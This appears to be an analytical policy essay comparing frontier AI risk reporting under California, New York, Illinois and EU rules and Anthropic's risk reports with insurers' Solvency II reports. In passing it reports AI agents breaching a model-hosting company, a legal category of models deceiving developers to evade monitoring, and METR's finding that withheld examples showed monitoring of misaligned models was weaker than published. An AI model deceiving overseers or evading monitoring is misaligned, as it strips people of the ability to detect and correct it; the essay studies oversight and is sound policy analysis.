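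The other public document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer need only give practical details, such as supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can include all this in a system card, the document on testing and behaviour that developers commonly publish with a new model.

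The confidential documents are summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of its models. The developer sends them to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. A model needs no transparency report while it stays in-house, and a developer may use one in its own research for months before releasing it, or never release it.

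SB 53 therefore divides information mainly by subject. Developers report the risks of released models to the public and the risks of internal use to the state, whereas an insurer's SFCR and RSR mostly cover the same subjects at different levels of detail.

The law does not specify what the quarterly summary must contain. Two pages could be enough, and a company that has assessed nothing may have nothing to summarise. However, the company's own framework must cover the assessment of internal use, and the company must follow that framework, which limits its ability to avoid reporting by not doing assessments.

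Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights without authorisation, and this results in death or injury;
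- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

This is a high threshold, and a break-in that injures nobody will usually fall outside the four categories. In 2026 OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and California officials said the incident did not have to be reported, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. GovAI recommends extending the reporting duty to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Dutch insurers have a broader duty, since they must report material events even if no policyholder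 has lost money.

The California Legislature exempted incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public records law. The exemption also covers reports in which employees who work on these risks warn the Attorney General of a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. Only officials with a specific need to know may see the internal-use summaries. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report on incidents every year in anonymous, aggregated form, a requirement that resembles the exception in Solvency II's secrecy rule.

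A developer may remove passages from its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. It doesn't need anyone's permission, and it doesn't have to send the original to the state. An insurer, by contrast, needs its supervisor's consent to leave an item out of the SFCR and must then report the item in the RSR.

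SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation by a large developer, which is at most 0.2% of any such company's revenue.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, describes an approach in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check the claims. According to the report, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the companies' frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The text of SB 53 provides much more for company design and disclosure than for public checks on what companies claim.

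### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports required by the act as identical to California's. A company can therefore probably publish one set of documents for both states, though New York asks for a description "in detail".

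The bigger differences are in what the state receives. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe it has occurred. Internal-use summaries are due every three months here too, but the state must agree to any other schedule. Every large developer must also file a disclosure statement that names its main owners and a contact person, and renew it every two years. It must also pay a share of the cost of administering the law.

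These documents go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's insurers and already receives confidential ORSA reports from larger insurance groups. The office reports to the Superintendent of Financial Services, so from January one official will be responsible for both kinds of risk reporting. The act doesn't move any insurance examiners to the new office, and experience with actuarial reports may not help much with a test of whether a model deceives its developer. Still, the department has long kept companies' information confidential and questioned their assessments of their own risks.

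The office can also make rules, and the act specifically allows it to consider further reporting or publication requirements. Rulemaking would be the simplest way for an American state to move towards the insurance design, because the office could propose fixed contents for the quarterly summary without a new statute.

The confidentiality clause in New York's act seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts internal-use reports made under section 1421 from the state's freedom of information law, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. California's law has the correct section in the matching clause, so New York's drafters may have moved the duty and forgotten to update the reference. A court would probably read the clause as they intended, since the act elsewhere requires a way to submit the summaries confidentially. The office may pass both the summaries and incident reports to other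 government bodies, while California's law provides only for passing on incident and employee reports.

The Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 is the first in the country to require a yearly independent audit of large developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its disclosure statement and whistleblower rules apply from 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Internal-use summaries go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and incident reports go to that agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

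The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the one the governor signed, describes the audit in detail. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

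The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it deviated and why, and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and send the redacted copy to the state. Officials who ask for access to the report also get a redacted version. The bill exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public records requests, though it gives the state no right to obtain one.

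Under Solvency II's new rules, the supervisor receives the auditor's report but the public does not. In Illinois, the public and the state receive the same redacted version of an AI developer's audit report, so the state sees less than an insurance supervisor does. The Illinois audit tests whether the developer complied with the act, including whether it followed its own framework, so a developer with weak thresholds could pass by following them carefully.

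Once all three laws apply in full, a developer on the default schedule will send four internal-use summaries a year to each of three agencies, 12 in total. All three agencies could receive the same four documents, though no state law prescribes a common format.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the EU threshold or learning that it will. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Article 53 also requires it to keep technical documentation, with contents listed in an annex, and to give it to the AI Office on request. The Commission has been able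 to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

Most of the reporting detail comes from the code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

Signatories must give the AI Office two main documents. They must send their safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and a model report by the time they place the model on the EU market. A signatory acting in good faith can send an interim model report and take up to 15 more business days to send the full one. Both documents must be unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions.

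Under the code, a model report must cover the model's capabilities and tendencies, the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It must also cover the safeguards and the results of evaluations, with sample inputs and outputs. Signatories must include reports from independent evaluators where confidentiality terms allow, or explain why there were none. They must update the report when they have grounds to think its justification has weakened, and at least every six months for their most capable models.

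This document is the closest of the AI documents to an insurer's confidential reports. It covers a common list of questions, as the RSR does, and gives the company's own judgement and the assumptions behind it, as the ORSA supervisory report does. However, the developer compares its risks with acceptance criteria it wrote itself, whereas an insurer has to compare its judgement with a capital requirement set by law.

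Under the code, signatories publish summarised versions of the framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", with material removed to protect safeguards and commercially sensitive information. The developer is the first to judge whether publication is necessary. Insurance law attaches no such condition to the SFCR. The largest developers publish anyway, and California requires them to.

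Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, including its AI Office, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. They may share it with authorities outside the EU that have agreed to confidentiality arrangements. These rules are close to professional secrecy under Solvency II. They give European officials a legal basis for holding unredacted reports that officials in California currently have no right to receive.

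The EU system is weaker on models that stay inside the company. The model report is due when a model reaches the market, and the act's recitals exclude purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. A model that a company uses only to speed up its own research could therefore appear in a confidential summary sent to California but not in any report to the EU.

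The EU's incident reporting rules are broader than California's. The code's deadlines range from two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and cover serious cybersecurity breaches. GovAI reports that OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach. However, the EU rules don't require an independent investigation, nor do they require developers to routinely share lessons with each other.

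### What companies report by choice

Some developers report more than these laws require. The most elaborate system is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Its July 2026 version commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all released models and any internal model that the company has found to pose significantly greater risks of automated research or of misalignment (pursuing aims its developer did not intend). If the company reaches that finding about an internal model between reports, it publishes an analysis within 30 days.

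The policy requires each report to describe the threats considered, the evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour, the safeguards and how well they work, and the risk that remains. The report must also give an overall assessment and explain why the benefits justify the risk. The company must also report noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from those in the previous report. This resembles a comparison the insurance reform drops from the RSR, which sets results against projections.

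Each report has several versions. At least 200 employees receive the final version without redactions, all staff with regular clearance receive one with minimal redactions, and the public receives a third. The underlying report goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the ordinary shareholding structure that helps to oversee the company. Any outside reviewers see everything except what the company must withhold by law or to protect its legal rights. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had a version of the February 2026 report with five passages that the public could not read, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

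The grounds for redaction are broader than California's and include legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The list is explicitly open-ended. The company discloses each redaction and aims to give a short reason for it. Headings can also be redacted. Anthropic has published what appears to be the February report, and its contents page lists one appendix only as redacted.

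Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the redactions would stop an outside safety researcher from judging the conclusions. The company's leaders, its board or the trust decide whether the redactions go that far. The trust can also ask for a review at any time, a power that Anthropic (2026) added in April.

The procedures for these reports do not list any government as a recipient of the fuller version. In insurance, the supervisor is the main reader of the confidential layers, and employees are entitled only to the main results. Giving an unredacted report to 200 employees provides a different safeguard, since any of them might object if the public version were misleading, although they work for the company and may hold its shares.

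The public version can still be frank. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) draws on Anthropic's report of 14 August. In that report, the company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an internal model it does not plan to release. Few insurers would volunteer anything like this in their public solvency reports (SFCRs). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the added transparency as valuable but notes that it still depends largely on the company's own reporting.

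The company can also rewrite its scaling policy. It issued five versions, from 3.0 to 3.4, between 24 February and 8 July 2026, some with only minor changes. The company published a separate framework in December 2025 to comply with California's SB 53, so breaking a promise in the scaling policy does not automatically break that law.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie their reporting more closely to individual models. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff write internal reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards for a group that advises the company's leaders. OpenAI publishes the scope of the tests, the results and its reasons for releasing the model, but may summarise or redact this information to protect safety or intellectual property.

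The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers governments in more detail. If a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, the company "aims to" share information with the appropriate authorities, wording that leaves it considerable discretion. The company has also published framework reports on particular models, including Gemini 3 Pro. Neither of these versions commits its company to report regularly on the combined risk of all its models. An equivalent of the SFCR would need to do so, because an SFCR covers the whole insurer rather than one policy.

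### Following one removed passage

An invented case shows how much the information people receive depends on who they are. In March 2028, outside testers find a way to get past a new model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. The developer fixes most of the weakness and releases the model in June. The draft system card describes the method, but the developer removes that passage from the published version to protect public safety, as most people would want.

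In California, the public sees a note that a passage has been redacted and roughly why. The developer keeps the unredacted passage until at least 2033. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't automatically receive it, because the summaries sent to the office cover internal use, and there is probably no reportable incident since nobody has been hurt. The same is true in New York unless its new office has made a rule by then. In Illinois, the auditor can read the passage, but only to check compliance, and the state receives the redacted audit report.

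If the developer has signed the EU code, the AI Office should receive an unredacted account of the evaluation results and the safeguards, along with the testers' report if its confidentiality terms allow. It is the only public authority of the four that should learn how serious the weakness was, though it may not have the staff to use that information. If the developer had never released the model, the states could receive a summary and the AI Office nothing.

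### Proposals to add more

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), three proposals in the US Congress would each create a regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would add these evaluations but no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see evidence not included in any report.

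None of the three would override stronger state laws. California and New York can let a developer follow an equivalent federal regime instead of their own incident-reporting rules. The developer would still have to send New York copies of its reports.

The United Kingdom has no comparable statute. According to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026), a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first.

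### The nearest insurance counterparts

The table compares the AI documents with Solvency II's reports under the rules that apply from 30 January 2027.

| AI document | Who receives it | Nearest insurance document | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California, New York, Illinois from 2028) | The public | The insurer's internal policy for its ORSA | The framework is public; the developer sets its own thresholds |
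| Transparency report or system card | The public | Professional part of the SFCR | Covers one model at release, not the whole company every year |
| Internal-use summary | A state agency | ORSA supervisory report | Due every quarter, but with no prescribed contents |
| Critical safety incident report | A state agency; in Illinois also the Attorney General | Separate notice of a material event | The American threshold is much higher |
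| Model report under the EU code | AI Office | RSR, with parts of the ORSA supervisory report | Rests on a voluntary code; due when a model reaches the market |
| Published summary under the EU code | The public | SFCR | Required only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Illinois audit report | Developer in full; the state and the public with redactions | Auditor's report on the SFCR balance sheet | Tests compliance; the state doesn't get the full report |
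| Anthropic's unredacted risk report | Staff, board, trust and some reviewers | The insurer's internal ORSA report | No duty to send it to a regulator |
| Anthropic's public risk report | The public | SFCR | Includes the company's own judgement of its overall risk |

The last row reverses the insurance arrangement. An insurer publishes a ratio calculated to a legal standard and reports its own estimate of its needs in confidence. AI law has no standard measure of risk to publish, so a developer can only tell the public about its overall risk by publishing its own opinion.

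AI reporting has no equivalent of Solvency II's quantitative templates. An insurance supervisor can compare 50 insurers by their solvency ratios, but AI developers don't have to state their risks as numbers. Two developers may both call a risk "low" and mean probabilities that differ by a factor of ten.

The EU code prescribes the contents of a full confidential report for companies that sign it, but no US state prescribes the contents of a confidential risk assessment. State laws require incident reports to contain little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. They also have no equivalent of the Solvency II rule that moves an item withheld from the SFCR into the RSR, so a developer can redact a passage from the public document without showing it to any official.

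There is no short version for ordinary readers either. The risk report with the redacted appendix is more than 100 pages long, according to its contents list, and system cards can be longer. Illinois will require a high-level summary of the audit, but that will cover whether the company followed the rules. No law requires developers to give parents or school governors an equivalent of the five-page part for policyholders.

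## When the public and private versions of an AI risk report differ

Anthropic published its second risk report, which covers its models up to 15 July, on 14 August 2026. It released a redacted version to the public and gave a fuller one to some employees and outside reviewers. METR read the fuller version, reviewed two of its sections, and studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Because METR published its findings, outsiders can learn something about how the two versions differ.

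### What the report argues

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its argument about misalignment as eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning an ability to do harm unnoticed. Others are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from some kinds of misalignment it doesn't know about. An appendix describes how the company monitors the models its own staff use. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low.

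How much a removed passage matters depends on which claim it supports. Removing a detail about monitoring matters little to a reader who accepts the report's conclusion because the models can't do much in secret, but it matters more to one who was relying on the monitoring.

Before publication, Anthropic had one of its own models check the draft against internal messages, documents and code. The Next Web reports that the model's review described the misalignment section as largely faithful, but one part of it as "more reassuring than the full record supports". The review also criticized Anthropic for redacting an entire incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment, when it could have published an abstracted account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but still left the incident out. A company's own model is an odd choice of auditor, and the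 review took 24 minutes, but its criticisms went against the company's interest and gave readers a reason to ask about the missing incident.

### What METR could see and say

METR's access and Anthropic's control over the text both varied between engagements. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. METR had much more access for two documents it published on 5 November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For comparison, the table includes a September summary in which METR (2026) assessed a single model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before its release.

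| METR's document | What METR received | Anthropic's power over the text | What METR could say, or did say, about changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, ten business days of access to the model | Review and edit | METR wrote the first draft and signed off on the final text |
| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October | The internal risk report only | Veto publication, or redact any part | Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions |
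| Review of the automated research section, 5 November | The private risk report and extensive other non-public data | Redact any non-public information | METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether its findings depended on it |
| Assessment of research acceleration, 5 November | Internal data and interviews with staff | Redact any non-public information | The same right, which METR used to report that it had lost most of its best evidence |

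A veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because reviewers who want their work published may soften it. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes, mostly to wording, after hearing from Anthropic. Their published conclusions were critical enough to suggest that the veto hadn't softened them much, though outsiders can't compare the drafts.

### The withheld examples

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the misalignment section's conclusion, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or alignment training. They described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

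METR's reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have reached the same overall rating as METR but trusted the monitoring too much.

That error matters more as models improve. If the risk is low because the models can't do much harm unnoticed, a more capable model will have to be safe for some other reason, such as monitoring. The public evidence was too favourable about monitoring, which the next report may have to rely on.

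Anthropic had a plausible reason to withhold such examples, since a detailed account of what monitoring misses could help someone evade it. But METR could say whether the examples supported or weakened the report's conclusions without describing them. That is the useful part for most readers, who had to wait more than nine weeks for it.

### Had AI doubled the pace of progress?

The section on automated research covers AI doing the work that produces better AI. A factor of two matters here because of a threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the July version, under which the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects its models' capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the faster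 improvement, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

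The public sentence is hard to call false because it matches Anthropic's best estimate, but it omits the company's doubt about which side of the threshold it was on. METR raised that doubt in its review, agreeing that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finding it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In a later benchmark analysis, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the evidence could barely distinguish a figure below two from one above it. If we loosely treat the interval as a probability distribution, with errors following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure exceeds two. A company with evidence like this could honestly write "just below two" or "possibly above two", but the two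 phrases would give readers different impressions of whether the threshold had been crossed. These data run to October, so they can't settle what Anthropic should have written about July.

By early November the company had used stronger words with investors, telling them in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra notes. Some of the change may reflect real progress since the summer.

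### Missing evidence and changed conclusions

Anthropic's public and private versions differ in two ways. In the public misalignment section, the company left out examples that supported a less favourable view of its monitoring. In the section on automated research, it gave the public a firmer answer than it gave private readers.

Readers can make some allowance for removed evidence if they know about it, and Anthropic's reporting policy commits it to disclosing each redaction. They get no such warning when the public version states a firmer conclusion than the private one. "Not yet by a factor of 2" looks like a complete answer, and only someone who had read both versions could know that the company had written "plausible" in one of them.

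The usual reasons for secrecy also apply less to the admission that progress might have more than doubled. An example of failed monitoring might help an attacker, and a training result might help a competitor, whereas the admission describes no method that anyone could copy. It may still have been commercially sensitive, since rivals and investors would be interested in it, but that is a weaker reason to withhold a judgement about risk.

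The invented cyber insurer also had a public ratio of 160% and a private one of 128%, but each ratio measured its capital against a different standard. Anthropic gave different answers to the same question, which is harder to defend.

### What the public could check in November

METR's assessment of research acceleration had by far the deepest access of the three. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. According to Brinsa, they neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

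The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were not unanimous, and they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of them were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

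METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much a model improves from better methods, without more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A table like this shows readers which findings they have to take on trust, though it doesn't let them check those findings.

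The redactions left some conclusions better supported in public than others. METR published its analysis of the benchmark scores, so outsiders can argue with it. The estimate of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on analytical choices, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting most of the current acceleration to AI, according to Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted text. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among METR's central conclusions that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but the details of that are missing too. So the public can test how fast progress has been much better than it can test why, or whether it will continue, which are the questions that matter most to anyone worried about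 AI improving itself.

METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Publishing everything might therefore not have settled much. But the ambiguity also weakens the case for relying on one evaluator, because other competent evaluators might interpret the same evidence differently.

### Informing evaluators in place of the public

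Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) makes the case for this arrangement. The company says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives outside evaluators deep access, so that they can understand its systems nearly as well as it does, and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. The evaluators need expertise, and to be independent they should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

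Under the policy, six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the new terms in Ukrainian, and they are better for the evaluator than those of the October review. Anthropic gives up its veto and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

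The November documents are a poor test of the new terms because they describe a broader right, to redact any non-public information, and because work on them began two months before the announcement. The effect of the new terms will depend on how the company interprets its categories, since a broad reading of "model architectures" could cover a lot of research evidence.

METR's earlier work gives some support for relying on an evaluator, because it suggests that a careful outsider can find faults that a company's own reviewers miss. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's first risk report. It agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the company's evidence. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR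 expected the company to revise the public version.

The argument about competitors also has some merit. Someone who fears that AI is advancing too fast has good reason to want one company's best research methods kept from its competitors. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a particular redaction served. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, defended the redactions on both grounds but acknowledged, according to Brinsa, that they made METR's work harder to check.

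METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and warned that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. It also disclosed facts that bear on that judgement. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about this.

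METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for these assessments, which removes the most obvious pressure on it. METR still needs the company's permission to come back, whereas an insurance supervisor doesn't need an insurer's permission and by law receives the items that the insurer withholds from the public.

Evaluators also need more than access. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, stressed expertise and repeatable tests as well, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Other researchers can't repeat an analysis if they aren't allowed to see its inputs.

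### The limits of one company's case

The public knows about these differences because Anthropic wrote a fuller report, let METR read it and allowed METR to describe the result. A developer that did none of this would have no documented gap, however misleading its public statements were. The case therefore can't show whether Anthropic's public reports are more or less faithful than other developers'. It also doesn't show why the company chose the firmer wording on the factor of two, which could have been deliberate or the result of an editor trying to shorten the sentence.

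A METR pilot offers a little evidence from other companies. It ran in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and assessed the risk from AI agents used inside those companies. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no company redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. So an evaluator can sometimes publish its findings without losing most of its best evidence to redaction, although the pilot dealt with a different question, which may involve fewer trade secrets. METR has also assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, so it has no private account to compare with the public one.

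Even a complete private version covers only what the company thought to examine. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later found no clearly concerning misuse in the conversations its staff read, but it raised its February assessment of the risk from very low to low. The filters were still missing when the February report came out, and readers of the unredacted version would not have learned this, because Anthropic had not considered those platforms a source of risk.

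## Could frontier AI reporting copy the design?

Anthropic chose who could read its fuller risk report and on what terms. An insurer has no such choice, because Solvency II makes the supervisor the reader of the confidential reports and lists what they must contain. A legislature that wanted the same arrangement for frontier AI developers would have to accept five premises:

1. A competent supervisor receives the confidential layers and keeps them secret.
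2. A common measure anchors every layer, as the SCR does for insurers.
3. Developers can divide the content by audience without misleading anyone.
4. Reporting cycles can fit models that change within months.
5. The supervisor can act on what it reads.

If all five hold, each audience gets a report it can use, and at least one reader with power over the developer sees everything. None of the five fully holds today, though changes to the design could make some of them hold.

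### Who has proposed something similar

No one appears to have proposed that AI developers produce the same set of reports that Solvency II requires of insurers. Most proposals borrow from banking or securities regulation, and they give more detail on who should oversee developers than on who should read each report.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) comes closest to layered reporting. It proposes that developers record every consequential decision, such as releasing a model or letting AI agents run. A supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would read a summary saying that the record exists, who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. The developer would have to give a reason and a time limit for anything it left out, and only the supervisor would learn the names of staff who had objected. However, each record would cover one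 decision, while an ORSA covers all of a company's risks.

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that these developers should be supervised as banks are, by officials with wide powers to gather information and discretion to act on it. The law would forbid developers to train models above a certain amount of computing power unless they accepted supervision. They would first file regular reports, and officials could then ask for more information, interview staff and sit in on meetings. Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should use supervision only where no other approach can work, and that frontier AI is such a case.

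Bennett's *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* uses the US Federal Reserve as its model. Fed examiners mainly check whether a bank has a sound process for finding and managing its risks, and only occasionally examine the risks themselves. Insurance supervisors review an ORSA in much the same way.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows from Basel III, the international capital rules for banks. The proposal covers models that developers use internally and includes standard measures of risk and public disclosure.

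The version with the most political support in the United States copies FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for securities brokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Thomas proposed it in April, Google adopted the structure in June, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, endorsed something like it in July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then helped develop a government plan, which the White House chief of staff was reviewing that month, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

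*Experts Everywhere* (2026), a post on the personal blog A Plebe's Site, rejects the whole approach. It attacks an opinion article that called bank supervision the best framework for AI companies, and objects to creating another regulatory bureaucracy. More detailed objections come from people who accept the comparison with finance but think the AI version leaves out what makes financial regulation work.

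*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether insurers that sell liability cover to AI developers would make the developers more careful. This differs from copying Solvency II because insurers would do the overseeing, whereas under Solvency II insurers must report.

### 1. A supervisor that can keep the secrets

If an insurer's RSR leaks, a competitor may learn its pricing plans. A full AI risk report might explain how to get past the safeguards meant to keep a model from helping someone build a biological weapon, so a leak could hurt people with no connection to the developer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* similarly points out that FINRA's examinations have never produced information that was itself a national security asset. Wills accepts that holding such information could make supervisors a target for hackers.

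Competent staff are also expensive. Thomas puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year and doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn that much.

Mehta worries that the government itself might misuse the reports, a risk that proposals of this kind seldom address. Officials could use safety reporting to watch a developer's capabilities, demand hidden access to its models or punish a company that had fallen out of favour. Insurance supervisors can abuse their powers too, but a forecast of an insurer's own funds is of little use to an intelligence service. Thomas adds that the US president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so formal independence would not keep politics out of the supervisor's decisions.

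These are good reasons to limit what the supervisor holds, but not to do without a supervisor. To judge a report, officials need to know that a weakness exists, how serious it is and whether it undermines the conclusion, but they seldom need their own copy of the method. Similarly, under Solvency II the insurer sends in the results of its ORSA and keeps the working file unless the supervisor asks for it.

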